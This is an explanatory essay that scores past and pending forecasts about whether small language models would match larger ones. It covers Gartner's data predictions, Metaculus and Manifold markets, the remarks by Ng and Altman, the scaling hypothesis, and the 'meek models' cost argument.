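Few people who expected small models to catch up gave both a date and a test. Most who did used forecasting sites, and many of their deadlines have passed or will pass within weeks. Predictions that named a specific older model, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, have done well. Predictions about using less data were worded too loosely to have a clear result.

### Gartner's "small and wide" data

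In May 2021, the research company Gartner (2021) predicted that 70% of organisations would shift their focus from "big" to "small and wide" data by 2025, so that AI would need less data. Its analyst Jim Hare argued that the pandemic had made historical data obsolete and was breaking many companies' models. Gartner's "small data" covers methods that need less data, such as learning from a few examples, synthetic data and *self-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. "Wide data" means combining many kinds of source, such as text, video and temperature readings.

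Nobody seems to have measured whether the shift took place, and the definitions leave it unclear what a survey should count. Self-supervised learning counts as a "small data" method, and pretraining is a form of it, so a company that uses ChatGPT would qualify even though the model was trained on trillions of tokens. Counted that way, the forecast may well have come true. Far fewer companies would qualify if each had to cut the amount of data it uses.

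Gartner's later surveys provide only indirect evidence on the question. Gartner (2025) lists data availability and quality as the top challenges in putting AI to use. This suggests that companies still depended heavily on data, although poor quality is a different problem from a shortage. Gartner (2026) ranks synthetic data generation second among uses of AI with positive returns, at 28%.

### Less text for pretraining

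In January 2023, Metaculus opened a question much closer to the claim about training text, *Will high-impact research on reducing the sample complexity of Large Language Model…* (2023). It concerns whether such research on pretraining would appear before 2026. Sample complexity is the amount of data a model needs to reach a given level of performance.

In December 2024, 31 forecasters on Metaculus together put the probability at 65%, with a range of 50% to 69%. A late-2025 version of the question's page shows 50%, but the site's slider for entering a forecast also starts at 50%, so the number may not reflect anyone's opinion. Forecasting closed at the end of 2025, and Metaculus plans to settle the question on January 1, 2027.

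The answer depends on how much impact counts as "high". Phi-1 came out five months after the question opened and cut the training text for short Python functions about a hundredfold. Developers of larger models have since adopted synthetic text, which is a good case for yes. But those developers also kept increasing the total amount of text. Most of the careful measurements of savings, including Qin's scaling law for repeated text, appeared in 2026, after the deadline.

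Forecasters grade probabilities with the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

B = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. If Metaculus settles the question as yes, the group's 65% forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. If it settles it as no, the forecast scores (0.65 − 0)² = 0.4225. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the group's score will be better than that by about 0.13 or worse by about 0.17.

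One result can't show whether 65% was a good forecast. A forecaster whose 65% predictions come true exactly 65% of the time will have an average Brier score of 0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225 = 0.2275, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Detecting that much skill takes a large number of questions, and there have been few about small models.

### An open model as good as GPT-4

In September 2023, Metaculus asked whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before January 1, 2025 (*Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable…*, 2023). The question attracted 108 forecasters and resolved yes. Their final probability of 99% earns a Brier score of 0.0001, but the answer was easy to guess by then because Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. A companion Metaculus question with a later deadline, *Will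 there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4…*, also resolved yes.

Numerical criteria can still require judgement. Manifold is a site where people bet mostly play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One user there set three tests for the question *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 on two of them, scoring 88.6% to 86.4% on MMLU and 96.9% to 96.3% on a set of school science questions. No score was available for the third because of possible contamination, so the user ignored it and resolved the market as yes.

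That model has 405 billion parameters, so it isn't evidence that small models can catch up. But the question might also have resolved yes if it had been limited to models with about 15 billion parameters, because Phi-4 beat the June 2023 GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond in December 2024.

### GPT-3.5 in a few gigabytes

Another Manifold market, *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?*, does concern small models. It resolves to the memory, in gigabytes, that the smallest qualifying model takes up. A model qualifies by scoring at least 70% on MMLU or 35% on GPQA Diamond. Developers may compress the model and let it reason at length, but they may not fine-tune it directly on the test.

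In September 2025, traders gave an 83% probability to an answer below 2 gigabytes, including 50% for 1 to 2 gigabytes. If GPT-3.5 had the 175 billion parameters that Microsoft's phi-1 paper lists, it would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The market's creator would count a model's compressed size only if someone had tested the compressed version. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 40% on GPQA and takes up 24 gigabytes uncompressed. The creator declined to use its compressed size of 12.4 gigabytes because the scores probably came from the original. A trader on Manifold then pointed to a test in which Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model, compressed to one byte per parameter, scored over 70% on MMLU, which put the answer below 6 gigabytes. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student model, at about 3 gigabytes, had missed the GPQA threshold by 1.2 points in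 January 2025.

Whichever range applies, a model using less than a fiftieth of GPT-3.5's estimated memory met the threshold in 2025. This is the clearest success among the dated forecasts, although MMLU and GPQA are broader than narrow tasks.

### An expert with fewer than 10 billion parameters

Jacob Pfau's Manifold question *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence?* set a much harder test. It resolves yes only if a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scores above 75% on GPQA, above 95% on MATH (the contest problems from which MATH500 is drawn) and above 80% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix real problems in open-source software, and the software's own tests check the repairs. The model has one minute per question. It may search a fixed database but may not use the internet or consult another AI, and clear evidence that it memorised the answers disqualifies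 it.

In July 2025, traders put the probability of success at 25% before 2027 and at 72% for the same test with a 2030 deadline. The 72% figure was unchanged in February 2026.

In the comments on the Manifold market for 2030, the trader AdamK gave an unusually detailed argument for yes. He had written it after OpenAI released o1 and posted a hash of the text so that he could later show he hadn't written it with hindsight. He argued that developers could distil small models on reasoning in which the necessary facts were already in the input. The models would learn to use their parameters for reasoning instead of storing facts, which a database would supply. Another trader thought that a model under 10 billion parameters could pass in theory but would not do so before 2030.

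By 2026, small models had met the science threshold but not the software one. The 3-billion-parameter *Nanbeige4.2 3B* scored 87.4% on GPQA Diamond, well above the required 75%, but 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The larger *Ornith 1.5 9B* scored 70.6% on the software benchmark, compared with 53.2% for the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Small models can probably meet the mathematics threshold, since DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model solved 92.8% of MATH500 in January 2025.

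Ornith fell short by 9.4 points, or 47 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The time limit makes the test even harder. Pfau expected the fastest hardware to allow more than 100,000 tokens in a minute, or about 1,700 a second. The market has less than four weeks left and will probably resolve no, in which case the 25% forecast from July 2025 would score 0.0625.

### Predictions without a deadline

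Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research lab, publicly argued for small data at about the same time as Gartner. *This A.I. entrepreneur is working to bring machine learning to more industries* (Hou, 2021) reports that Ng had once built a vision system with 350 million images, but most of the manufacturers he asked had about 50 or fewer. In an interview, *Unbiggen AI* (Strickland, 2022), he said that 50 really good examples were enough to build something valuable, such as a system that inspects products for defects.

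Ng was talking about images and gave no date. He also expected small organisations to start from pretrained networks, according to Landing AI's *How Data-Centric AI Bolsters Deep Learning for the Small-Data Masses*, so his claim was about needing fewer task examples, not less pretraining data. For language models, his claim has held on some of Je and Raffel's 30 tasks, but most needed far more than 50 examples.

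Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a broader prediction in April 2023. He told an audience at MIT that the field was at "the end of the era" of giant models (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). He wanted developers to focus on capability and use fewer parameters, or several smaller models together, where that worked. According to The Decoder, he compared the race for parameters to the race for faster chip clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s, which lost its importance as chips improved in other ways.

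For a year or two the remark looked right, because Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about a ninth the size of GPT-4. But Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and DeepSeek's largest model grew from 671 billion parameters in December 2024 to 1.6 trillion in 2026. Altman later told an audience at Stanford that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided to me", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. Both statements can be true, since developers can scale text and compute without adding parameters, but this also makes the earlier remark hard to score.

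### The case for scale

Altman's later remark reflects the *scaling hypothesis*, the expectation that simple networks will keep improving as developers give them more parameters, text and compute. Reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay The Bitter Lesson that general methods that exploit cheaper computing eventually beat methods built on human insight. Independent writer Gwern Branwen made a similar case after GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and expected even larger networks to gain further abilities.

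Neither essay sets a date by which scale must win, but a May 2021 Metaculus question turns part of the idea into a forecast. *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models…* asks whether the learning curve will have slowed substantially for a model with 100 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. Its 29 forecasters put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Metaculus does not plan to settle the question until 2050. Developers have come much closer to the token count than to the parameter count. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, some of them from images, but its V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a sixtieth of the number in the question.

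The small-model forecast paired smaller models with less data, but scaling laws imply that bigger models learn more from the same data, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. This gain is limited because the penalties for limited size and limited text add up separately. Chinchilla's penalty was 0.085 for size and 0.142 for text. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could match Chinchilla with a text penalty of 0.227. By Hoffmann's formula, that would take about 270 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of what Chinchilla used. A developer could therefore save text by building a larger model, but would still need at least that much to match Chinchilla.

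Small models' progress doesn't refute the scaling hypothesis, because much of it came from training them on far more text. Some researchers now doubt the hypothesis for other reasons. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and predicting a return to research, "just with big computers". Sutton doesn't expect language models to represent the leading edge of AI for more than a decade, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored and pending forecasts.

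### Why so few forecasts have a clear score

A forecast that names GPT-4 has a fixed target, but "larger models" can mean whatever is newest when someone checks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how OpenAI released o1-preview seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which made the existing tests too easy to measure the best models. A forecast that smaller models would match the best models could have looked correct in August 2024 and wrong in October.

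Whether a small model matches a larger one can also depend on which ability the test measures. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. On a separate test of factual recall, the small model did worse, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30, so size helped within the same family.

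Deadlines also cause disputes. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as "False, but close" a 2024 forecast that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit into 256 gigabytes by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached that level in the fourth quarter. The same list marks as false a forecast that one line of research would produce a small model as good as GPT-4 within six months. The forecaster, who had given this a probability of about 75%, objected that the deadline of February 1, 2026 had not arrived. The forecast also required the model to keep learning while in use, so beating GPT-4 on GPQA, as some small models already did, was not enough to fulfill it.

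Other forecasts depend on numbers that companies don't publish. Traders on Manifold bet on whether developers would use more compute for post-training than for pretraining, then struggled to find a published count of operations for any 2025 model. The market's rules allowed it to end without a result if the answer stayed unclear.

### Forecasts still running

Gartner has replaced its 2021 forecast with two new ones. Gartner (2025) predicted in April that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models. In July, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative models that businesses use would be specific to an industry or a business function, up from 1% in 2024. It expected customers to spend $14.2 billion on generative models in 2025, including $1.1 billion (about 8%) on these specialised models.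 Only the April forecast is about size, because a model can be specific to an industry without being small. Checking the April forecast would require usage records from thousands of companies.

Two Manifold markets with 2027 deadlines have stricter criteria. One, *Will there be a more sample-efficient pretraining algorithm than next token prediction…*, requires a method that learns from unlabelled text and makes better use of it than ordinary pretraining in runs of at least 15 trillion tokens. Researchers must broadly accept that the method is superior, and someone must use it to train a model at least as good as GPT-4 by July 2027. Traders gave this a 43% chance in July 2025. The closest result so far may be Xu's method of hiding some of the preceding words, but Xu's team tried it only on small models and a tiny dataset.

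In the other market, Manifold's *Can model 90% as good as o4-mini be created with open source…*, a hobbyist can start from any open model released by June 2025, within certain size limits, and spend less than $500 on computing. Traders put the chance of success at 18%.

The most general argument that small developers will catch up comes from MIT. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model with a leading developer who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Each developer's loss then follows a formula based on Hoffmann's work:

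loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the effective compute. The table uses these constants to calculate the leader's budget and its advantage in loss.

| Years | Leader's budget per model | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage grows at first because its extra money buys large improvements. It then shrinks because both developers approach the minimum loss of 1.7, leaving the leader less to gain. Under the formula, the advantage peaks a little over three years after the start, although Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* gives roughly five years for the simulation. With the older exponent from Kaplan's scaling laws, the peak comes after about ten years.

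Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for users who only want to run a model. They assume that running a model of a given quality gets nine times cheaper each year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger every year, until it matches the best one available.

The argument is about money, and it doesn't imply that small models need less text. It also assumes that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability, which may be false. Gundlach and colleagues note that arithmetic makes up very few of the tokens in ordinary text, so mastering it barely lowers a model's loss. In games and other contests, a slight edge can also decide who wins. The formula describes only learning from human text, and training on rewards or synthetic data may change what models learn.

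The evidence they collected is mixed. Among commercial models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best model on MMLU-Pro narrowed. When they compared models by parameter count, which is closer to the question of small models, the gap appeared constant or growing. They expect the gap for 7-billion-parameter models to peak around 2027, a date they count from 2023, when they say models of that size were the best available. But GPT-4 came out in 2023 and was far larger, so that starting point looks too late. With an earlier one, the gap should already be closing.
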